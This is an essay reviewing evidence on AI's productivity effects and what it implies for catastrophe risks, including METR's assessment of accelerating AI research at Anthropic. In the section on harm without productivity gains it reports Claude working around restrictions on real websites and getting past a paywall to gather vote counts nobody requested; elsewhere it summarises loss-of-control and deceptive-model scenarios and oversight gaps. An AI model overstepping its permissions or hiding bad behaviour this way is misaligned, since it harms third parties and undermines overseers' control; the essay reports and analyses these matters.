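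Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) compares this to saying that 95% of drivers failed at driving when most of them don't own a car. The standard for success was also high. BigDATAwire says that pilots counted as failures if they brought some benefit but no lasting rise in profit. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the researchers' description of the successful 5% as "extracting millions in value". By that standard, a tool that saved a small firm $50,000 a year would count as a failure.

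Wiblin calls the headline "100% wrong" and thinks the real findings point to roughly the opposite. He is right about the headline, but the report shares the blame with journalists because its own summary goes from "no system in production" to "zero return". The 25% isn't solid evidence of success either. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations interviewed, only about ten had run a pilot, and two or three of those had succeeded. The study is too weak to count for or against D4.

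### What companies report about profit and productivity

Better surveys also find that most companies report little or no financial gain from AI so far. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit, ITPro reports. The year before, 39% said it had, and most of them put the effect at less than 5% of profit, according to Silicon Canals. Over the same year, the share of organisations rolling AI out widely rose from 38% to 44%, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026).

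McKinsey's 1,719 respondents had many different jobs and levels of seniority. A typical employee doesn't know how AI affected the company's profit, and the accounts don't show it, so the answers of both the 37% and the other 63% are opinions. The survey also provides little evidence about coding agents, because only 10% of respondents said their organisation was using agents widely in software engineering, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

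Senior executives are in a better position to know whether their firms gain from AI. Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks and a university to survey nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not changed how many people their firm employed over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed productivity, defined as sales per employee. The researchers converted the answers into numbers, for instance by counting a "small positive" effect as 2.5%. By this estimate, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% and left employment about the same.

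These executives' forecasts of their own firms' sales and staffing have tended to match what happened a year later. But estimating the effect of AI is harder, because an executive has to imagine the firm without it.

An executive could also easily miss a real gain from coding tools. Suppose the insurer employs 2,000 people, 100 of them developers, and AI lets the developers finish 10% more work, which Chen and Stratton's results don't rule out. For the whole company, that equals having 0.5% more staff. If sales per employee rose by about that much, the executive would probably report no effect, and the rise would be too small to distinguish from an ordinary good year. The three years also began before interactive agents were widely used.

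The surveys support D4 for most companies up to 2025, in that few had a gain large enough for managers to notice. They don't support the stronger claim that no organisation gains, because about one executive in ten reported some effect on productivity, and positive effects outnumbered negative ones in all four countries.

### Danish workers' pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, combined Denmark's unusually complete records of earnings and working hours with a late-2024 survey answered by about 25,000 workers. The survey covered 11 occupations that seemed especially likely to be affected by AI chatbots, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

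Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made no detectable difference to users' earnings or hours, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, for those who said they saved more than an hour a day, and for those whose employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and provided training. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT existed.

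Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these tasks existed only because of AI. For example, many teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI, which takes time but doesn't help students learn more. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average time saving at only 3%.

Pay and hours don't measure output, so this study doesn't show that AI has no economic effect, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. If employees produced 3% more in the same hours for the same pay, their employer would keep the whole gain and these records wouldn't change. The economists couldn't check for this because they had firms' financial data only up to 2022. The pay and hours records end in December 2024, before most developers had agents.

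The study is more informative about the job-loss form of C4. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't reduce their total hours compared with other workplaces, and again the study rules out a change of more than 2%. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but too few users moved to affect the average.

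### Young workers in exposed jobs

Stable averages can hide losses among people who are just starting work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for such losses in a sample of records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, with software development and customer service among the more exposed.

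Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of people aged 22 to 25 working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

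Firms were hiring fewer young workers rather than laying more of them off. The shortfall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and it didn't appear where they mostly use it for help with their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff.

Other things changed at about the same time. Interest rates rose in 2022, remote work may have made firms reluctant to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, allowing for each of these changes.

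| What the comparison allows for | Gap in job growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 (not significant) |

Interest rates have little effect on this comparison, and the gap kept widening after they peaked. The result also barely changes when computer occupations are excluded, so a slump in technology hiring isn't the main cause. The role of remote work is more contested. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring.

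Education is the most serious rival explanation. Allowing for it halves the gap, but that is hard to interpret because the jobs that need degrees are mostly the ones exposed to AI. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, the adjusted estimate of −9 is better. If they are struggling because AI can do what they learned at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. They found a similar gap in occupations with few graduates, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

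The exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and then lost about 30. A return to normal can explain only about 13 points of that fall.

Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, with an interval that includes zero. ADP's customers in the sample tend to be larger firms, and some young people may have found work at smaller ones. In professional, information and financial services, however, both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. The finding is therefore more reliable for office jobs in those industries than for young workers as a whole.

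Young people's employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The Danish study's economists calculate that the workplaces encouraging chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of the 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs, or about a quarter. The Danish and American studies could still both be right. A firm that hasn't yet adopted much AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve. The American data also run 18 months longer and include the period when agents spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which firms in their American sample adopted AI, so they can't repeat the Danish test.

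AI is a plausible partial cause of the shortfall, but nobody has established how much of it AI explains. The shortfall is also far from mass job loss. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by 6% over the period, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, it fell by only 2%, because many found less exposed work. Having to make that move is a real loss for someone who trained as a programmer, but these figures provide little support so far for the job-loss form of C4.

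Managers have also overestimated how soon AI would reduce their staff. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to cut their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later only 14% reported a cut, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Now 39% expect a cut in the coming year.

### The productivity J-curve

Defenders of AI can reply to D4 that the gains will come later. Firms that adopt a major new technology often have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and connect the new tools to old systems. Productivity may fall while they do this and rise afterwards, in a J-shaped curve. Imas suggests in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that we may now be on the downward part of the curve.

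Suppose a company normally produces 100 units of work a month. In the first year, AI adds 10 units a month but reorganising takes away 15, so output falls to 95. In the second year, AI adds 15 and reorganising takes away 5, so output rises to 110. In the third year, the reorganisation is over and AI adds 20, so output is 120. A study of the first year would find that AI reduced output. A study of the first 18 months would find average output of 100 units a month, and might conclude that AI had no effect.

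Some of the dip can also be an artefact of measurement, because a week of training produces something valuable that isn't counted as output. But McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found real losses in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a study of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers using AI in production lost productivity at first and gained later. MIT Sloan reports that the early losses were larger in older, more established companies.

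This is good evidence that a J-curve can happen, but the data predate ChatGPT and come from factories. A manufacturer may have to rearrange a production line before it can use AI, whereas a developer can install Claude Code in minutes. We should expect a smaller dip from coding tools, unless a company also reorganises how it reviews and releases software. The later gains were also measured in firms that survived the dip, and those firms may have been better managed from the start.

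### How to test whether gains are only delayed

Defenders of the J-curve could use it to excuse any disappointing result, because they can always say that the gains haven't arrived yet. It is useful only if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

If gains take two or three years, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should now be ahead of similar firms that adopted it in 2025. Researchers testing this would need to include firms that gave up on AI or went out of business, or they would be comparing only the successes. Humlum and Vestergaard looked separately at workers who had started using chatbots by late 2023 and found no rise in their earnings by the end of 2024. This counts slightly against delayed gains, but a year is a short time, and the study measured earnings rather than output.

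The J-curve also predicts that firms that spend more on reorganising should have a deeper dip and a larger gain afterwards. If a firm bought licences, changed nothing else and saw no benefit, the J-curve can't explain that result, because the firm had no reorganisation costs to recover from. A survey could test the prediction by asking what each firm spent on training and new procedures, then following its output for several years.

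The defender also has to say how long the dip lasts. Otherwise each new generation of tools could be used to excuse a further delay. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years, which sets an approximate deadline of the end of 2028. The researchers plan to repeat the surveys twice a year, so they will be able to check whether reported gains are on course. If firms that adopted AI in 2023 and reorganised around it still report no gain by the end of 2028, delay will be a poor explanation.

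Bottlenecks such as code review could also delay gains. On a J-curve, output falls at first and then recovers as the reorganisation takes effect. With a bottleneck, output need not fall, but waiting won't raise it. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by tracking both review queues and finished work at the same firms. If output rises only at firms that shorten their queues, the bottleneck was the main obstacle.

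## What productivity evidence can and cannot say about catastrophe

AI companies are software firms too, so slow reviews and scarce expertise could hold them back as they do an insurer or a bank. Whether this happens matters a great deal to the catastrophe view, which assumes that coding tools speed up AI research (C3). The later steps are that the resulting systems escape human control or displace most workers (C4), and that safeguards come too late (C5).

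### Job loss, misuse and loss of control

People who warn of catastrophe may mean any of three outcomes, and only one of them requires AI to be productive in ordinary work.

That one is mass job loss, in which employers replace workers with AI faster than people can find other jobs. Employers have little reason to do this unless AI does ordinary work well and cheaply, even counting the cost of checking and repairs.

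In a misuse catastrophe, someone deliberately uses AI to do enormous harm, such as making a biological weapon or shutting down a power network. Suppose a coding agent saves its million users no time on average, but lets ten of them write attack software that they couldn't have written without it. Those ten could do great damage even though a trial with 50 developers would find no effect.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers didn't intend and people can't correct or stop them. The systems would have to be very capable, but they could still save their users little time, for instance if people insisted on checking all of the output.

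Faster AI research could bring all three kinds of catastrophe closer. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe how dangerous abilities might arrive before the defences against them, workers might have less time to retrain, and people might lose track of what automated researchers are doing. They also think faster research could bring AI's benefits and better oversight tools sooner. So productivity inside a few AI companies matters for all of these catastrophes, while productivity elsewhere matters mostly for jobs.

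### The case for alarm

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building an AI far more capable than humans would lead to the most extreme outcome, human extinction. In their account, engineers grow an AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it will pursue. A system that succeeds at hard tasks will pursue goals persistently, but not necessarily the ones its trainers intended. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had children, yet people invented contraception. An AI far more capable than humans would have little reason to keep them alive, since they consume resources it could use and might build a rival to it. It would win any conflict with them, and engineers would have to get their first attempt right because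 they can't safely practise.

This argument doesn't depend on how much time an average programmer saves. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, and they would want to stop its development even if today's agents helped no one. Their argument does depend heavily on whether engineers really get only one attempt. If abilities grow gradually, weaker systems with bad aims will fail in ways that people can learn from, but there may be no such warning if abilities jump, which is one reason C3 matters.

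*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a jump. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses coding agents in its own research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. By March 2027 it has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because research needs more than code. Later models take over the research itself, and staff find evidence that one of them is deceiving the company. The scenario has two endings: OpenBrain either continues for fear of losing to China, and AI eventually wipes out humanity, or it slows down and keeps control of its AI.

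Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore accept that bottlenecks take away most of the gain from faster coding, and their scenario still ends in disaster within a few years. Coding tools explain the speed of events in the scenario, but the disaster also requires a deceptive model and a company willing to ignore the warning.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against the catastrophe view comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with technologies such as electricity and the internet, so they don't hold the dismissal view either. They mainly argue that better AI methods, useful products and widespread use are separate stages, and that use spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned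 the buildings and the work to suit the motors. If AI is similar, its effects will spread over decades, and workers and governments will have time to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate what a system can do from the power people give it. An owner would normally want to see a system work reliably on tasks where mistakes do little harm before trusting it with tasks where they could do more. Restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs can then limit the damage from failures. To prevent misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would put many of the defences in the systems that attackers target. A model that helps someone write a persuasive email lacks the information to tell whether it is for a customer or a fraud victim, but the recipient's spam filter has more information to use.

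Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow change fits the company records well, which show large gains in code and small gains in finished work. It is most reassuring about jobs and less so about AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research months before customers see it. Developers have also given agents access to their files and the internet quite quickly, so people may not always wait for the record of reliability that Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to demand.

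### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

The best evidence on C3 comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of test results, computing power and staffing.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI publishes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper, explains the method, which estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together on one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

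The figure depends on METR's analytical choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. Allowing for this, METR still thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark.

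METR tentatively guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add up, the new pace of 1.9 consists of the old pace of 1, about 0.7 from AI and 0.2 from everything else. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

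Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR took no payment, and it published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

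Epoch AI found an acceleration similar to the one in late 2025, of about 90%, in April 2024, when coding agents were hardly in use. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so a near doubling of the pace doesn't have to come from AI doing AI research. METR itself thinks that other factors influenced the late 2025 acceleration.

Another possible cause is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, as distinct from training the finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their extra ideas. Counting those chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50% in his model, so AI would add less than 0.45 to the old pace of 1. His argument starts from Anthropic's incentives,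 and the redacted evidence may well include the figures needed to settle it.

C3 is therefore probably true at Anthropic. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the public evidence is consistent with anything from a modest contribution to most of a doubling.

### From eight times the code to faster research

An independent estimate of the effect starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa calculated that this rise would mean 2.8 times the research output for someone who used to spend half her time coding, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work.

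The elasticity matters a lot if we know only how much *faster* coding has become, but surprisingly little if we know how much *more* code people produce. The middle column below applies the bottleneck formula to a researcher who codes eight times as fast, and the last column gives Kwa's results for one who produces eight times as much code.

| Elasticity | Research output if coding is eight times as fast | Research output if she produces eight times as much code |
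|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.8 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

The last column barely changes because the amount of code already reflects how people chose to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work (an elasticity of 0.5), a sensible researcher moves most of her coding time to other work, so she produces eight times as much code only if coding is about 23 times as fast. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 2), she spends 83% of her time on it, and coding needs to be only 4.8 times as fast. Her overall output is nearly the same in both cases. This is partly luck, because the effects of the elasticity happen to cancel when code output rises about 7.4 times but wouldn't for a hundredfold rise.

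The calculation is more vulnerable to doubts about the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of the figure of eight, calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same result, which is roughly what METR's first trial suggests, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Researchers may also produce code they barely need, or spend too long coding because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, for coding agents alone.

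A researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done doesn't make the whole company's research 2.5 times as fast, because her experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a formula that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested:

research progress = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With 2.8 times the labour and no extra chips, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's 1.8 is close to METR's later 1.9, but it covers research alone, while METR's figure also includes the steady growth in training runs, which AI did not speed up.

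Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result and reaches a much higher figure for labour. If a company's training runs use three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit go six times as far (Epoch AI's estimate for the industry), its effective computing power grows by a factor of 18 a year. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of that growth into one, a factor of 18 × 18 = 324. If computing power still only triples, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 108, which would have taken 2.6 years at the old pace.

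So methods must improve 2.6 times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important, and researchers get no extra chips, their labour must become 2.6², or about 7, times as productive. Cotra's range is 4 to 9, which she raises to perhaps 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report 12.

Self-reports deserve little weight here. METR (2026), in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, thought that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such answers are hard to calibrate. In April 2026, when Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a gain of that size "very unlikely" if it meant they did everything four times as fast.

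Extra chips could explain most of the difference between Kwa and Cotra. If Anthropic gave its researchers 2.6 times as much computing power for experiments as it otherwise would have, their labour would need to be only 2.6 times as productive, which is almost exactly Kwa's central estimate. The true figure could easily be higher than his, because the agents improved between spring and autumn and they help with more than code.

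### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

AI could speed up AI research once without continuing to accelerate it. The feedback loop between better AI and faster research may die out, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a condition that many models use, based on the ratio of growth in AI software efficiency to growth in the research effort behind it. If the ratio is above 1, AI researchers can keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

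Suppose AI does all the research, and its first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, they finish it in nine months (12 × 1.5/2). If it takes three times as much work, they need 18 months.

The need for chips to run experiments can change the result. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the labour without adding chips makes research only about 1.46 times as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it therefore takes slightly longer.

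| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Do chips for experiments limit research? | Months for the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | No | 12, 9, 6.8 |
| 1.5 times | Yes | 12, 12.3, 12.6 |
| 3 times | No | 12, 18, 27 |

The same improvement in AI could therefore lead to runaway or steady progress, depending on how much research relies on experiments. Better software might also reduce the resources that experiments need, which would make them less of a limit on progress.

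*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December 2026 article by Anthropic's chief science officer, contains evidence for both sides. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, less than outsiders had usually estimated. This makes the loop look stronger, because AI researchers can improve algorithms without waiting for new chips. It also lowers the labour gain that METR's result implies. In the extreme case where training runs didn't grow at all, methods would have to improve only twice as fast, and labour would have to be four times as productive instead of seven.

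Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with a low training cost for a finished model, since a company may first run thousands of experiments to find out how to train it cheaply. The need for computing power suggests that a company can't replace chips with AI researchers indefinitely.

In such estimates, "algorithms" includes better training data as well as better model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny by current standards, so the proportions may be different at the frontier. Coding agents can help to filter data, but if the best new data comes from paying experts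 to write it, faster coding will help less.

Human judgement could be the other limit. In April 2026, Anthropic said its acceleration was concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than deciding what to research. By autumn, METR still understood that AI could not on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

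Judgement may slow AI research less than code review slows an ordinary firm. A reviewer at the library has to judge whether a change suits the borrowers. An AI researcher can often train a small model and check its pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. Kaplan writes that this loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be. Agents tend to do best when a computer can score the result. But some methods help only in very large training runs, as Davidson explains, so a small test can miss a good idea, and someone still has to decide which ideas to try in a large run.

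Forecasts of where this leads differ enormously. In September 2026, before METR's assessment came out, Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details on bottlenecks are redacted. A year of faster progress is too short to distinguish a loop that sustains itself from a single step up in pace. Naam's claim that there was no visible acceleration now looks wrong, but he could still be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

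### Harm without any gain in productivity

C4 doesn't require an AI that saves time. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies, during tests and in the company's own work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

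A similar case shows why a productivity study would miss this. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude was working on an internal statistics project when it got past a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic says Claude didn't access any individual voter's records. A study that timed the project would probably have counted the shortcut as time saved, because the data arrived sooner than if a person had stopped to ask about the fee.

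Average gains also provide no information about rare events. Suppose an agent saves people no time overall and oversteps a restriction in one session out of 100,000. At ten million sessions a day, it would do so in 100 sessions a day. Doubling the agent's speed wouldn't change the rate per session, though it might lead people to run more sessions.

These incidents support only part of C4. They are good evidence that a capable system will sometimes pursue a task in ways its makers don't want, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But Anthropic could cut off the access once it knew about the problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The incidents are weak evidence about a system that could resist losing access.

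### Fast progress with low risk

Large gains don't prove that people are losing control either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. METR's evaluators, who had unusual access, reached this conclusion even though they thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the acceleration of AI research.

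Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a much darker conclusion from the same assessment. He writes that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, would be "likely to cause everyone to die" if it happened this quickly, though he also lists ways it might not happen, including a decision by the companies to stop. METR's data support his worry about the date. They don't cover whether the resulting systems would have lethal aims, so that part of his conclusion needs an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's.

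### Whether safeguards keep up

C5 is about the speed of safety research relative to research on abilities. Suppose a dangerous ability is 36 months away at the old pace, and safety researchers need 24 months to learn how to control it, so they will be ready a year early. If research on abilities doubles its pace and safety research doesn't, the ability arrives after 18 months and the safety researchers are six months late. If safety research doubles its pace too, they finish in 12 months and are six months early.

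Productivity evidence could therefore help researchers judge C5 if they measured safety teams separately. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, or on how often its errors get past human reviewers. They suspect that safety work is harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its bad behaviour can look as though it has improved.

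Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check and by leaving them less familiar with the details. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor agents constantly, which few human employees would accept.

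Governments and companies could also slow AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each company set limits on pretraining loss and not pass them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks, including that this loss leaves out the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Cheaper training makes another kind of safeguard harder to apply. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that many proposed treaties rely on monitoring large computing clusters, which a developer outside the monitored group may not need. A reply notes that Anthropic's figure covers most of its 2026 models and probably not the strongest ones, so this problem may be less immediate than it sounds.

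### Which results should change the odds

A result should raise someone's estimate of a catastrophe only if that result is more likely in worlds heading for the catastrophe than in other worlds. Suppose a reader puts the chance that people lose control of AI at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If she thinks a doubling in the pace of AI research is twice as likely in worlds where people lose control, learning of the doubling moves her odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If she thinks it is only 1.1 times as likely, because most worlds with fast progress turn out fine, she moves to 11%. Two people who fully accept METR's findings can therefore change their estimates by very different amounts.

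| Result | Mass job loss | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers produce more code, but firms finish no more work | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Firms in many industries finish much more work per employee | Higher | Little change | Slightly higher |
| AI research speeds up, and more chips don't explain it | Higher, and sooner | Higher, and sooner | Higher, and sooner |
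| Good trials of the best tools find no gain for years | Much lower | Slightly lower | Lower, mainly in the near future |
| Safety research speeds up more than other AI research | Little change | Lower | Lower |

Of the feared catastrophes, mass job loss depends most on ordinary productivity, because employers won't replace people with tools that don't get the work done. Even a large productivity gain shouldn't raise the estimated risk much on its own, since cheaper software may lead customers to order more of it. A gain accompanied by falling employment across many occupations would be much stronger evidence, but so far payroll data show an employment shortfall mainly among young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

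The useful evidence about misuse is how much the tools help the few people who want to do harm, and how quickly defenders can respond. A finding that the average developer saves 20% of her time is almost no evidence about either. Years without any productivity gain would lower the estimated risk of misuse a little, because tools that can't help professionals are less likely to help attackers.

Productivity evidence bears on the risk of losing control of AI mostly by helping us estimate when powerful systems might arrive. If the best tools brought no gain for years because they lacked ability, powerful systems would probably be further away. If they brought no gain because people checked everything carefully, we would learn little about the tools' ability, and the checking would itself be a safeguard. For the same reason, a firm that speeds up because agents make fewer mistakes should worry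 us less than one that speeds up just as much because nobody reviews the agents' work any more.

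## Why the two sides do not converge, and which studies could move them

Two people can accept the same findings and still disagree about the danger. In much of the public argument, though, people don't yet agree on the findings, because they have used different tools or read different parts of the same study.

### Different tools, tasks and workplaces

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had led AI work at Tesla and worked at OpenAI, posted that there was "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, he complained that many people had based their view of AI on one session with ChatGPT's free version. A second group paid for the newest coding agents and used them for programming, mathematics or research, where progress had been fastest. Karpathy thought the two groups were "speaking past each other".

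He is probably right about many people. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, so someone who asks a chatbot for travel tips will have seen less of it. Axios also reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users try harder tasks and succeed more often, though people who kept failing may have given up.

But using the best tools doesn't always win people over. The developers in METR's first trial had some of the best models of early 2025 and still took longer with them than without them. Axios also describes a third group, "resisters", who understand AI and want no part of it. Most of its examples are protests and attacks, such as gunfire at an Indianapolis legislator's home, which don't show that the people involved understand AI. A better example is Darren Mart, the Microsoft engineer who said Claude had built about 95% of an application and disliked what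 this did to his job. Some people partly agree with both sides. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a September column, called AI underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory.

Workplaces differ too. In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, Avdi says he uses the tools reluctantly but has delivered more code in a year than he thought possible, much of it among his best. He compares the argument to one from the 2000s, when many programmers were sure that nobody really wrote tests before code or worked in pairs all day, though he was doing both. A colleague suggested that the doubters' organisations make it impossible to succeed with such methods.

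This fits Chen and Stratton's finding that code review absorbs much of the gain at ordinary firms. A freelancer who approves his own changes and an engineer who waits a week for a reviewer could both be reporting accurately. But Avdi's account is a self-report, and he is building a course on coding agents.

### What Anthropic's staff and the public disagree about

For Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the views of the company's staff and the American public in *The AI expectations gap*. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), they asked 1,334 staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today but very different expectations. If experience with AI explained most of the split, they should have disagreed about its present abilities too.

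| Belief | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| With AI, a task that suits it takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

(The second and third rows cover only Americans with jobs, and the last only those who use AI at work.)

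The last row concerns the present, so the agreement about today is only partial. People can agree that AI can write a report and still disagree about how much time that saves. When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median American's answers implied 5.4% economic growth in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. PyTorchKR notes that beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap.

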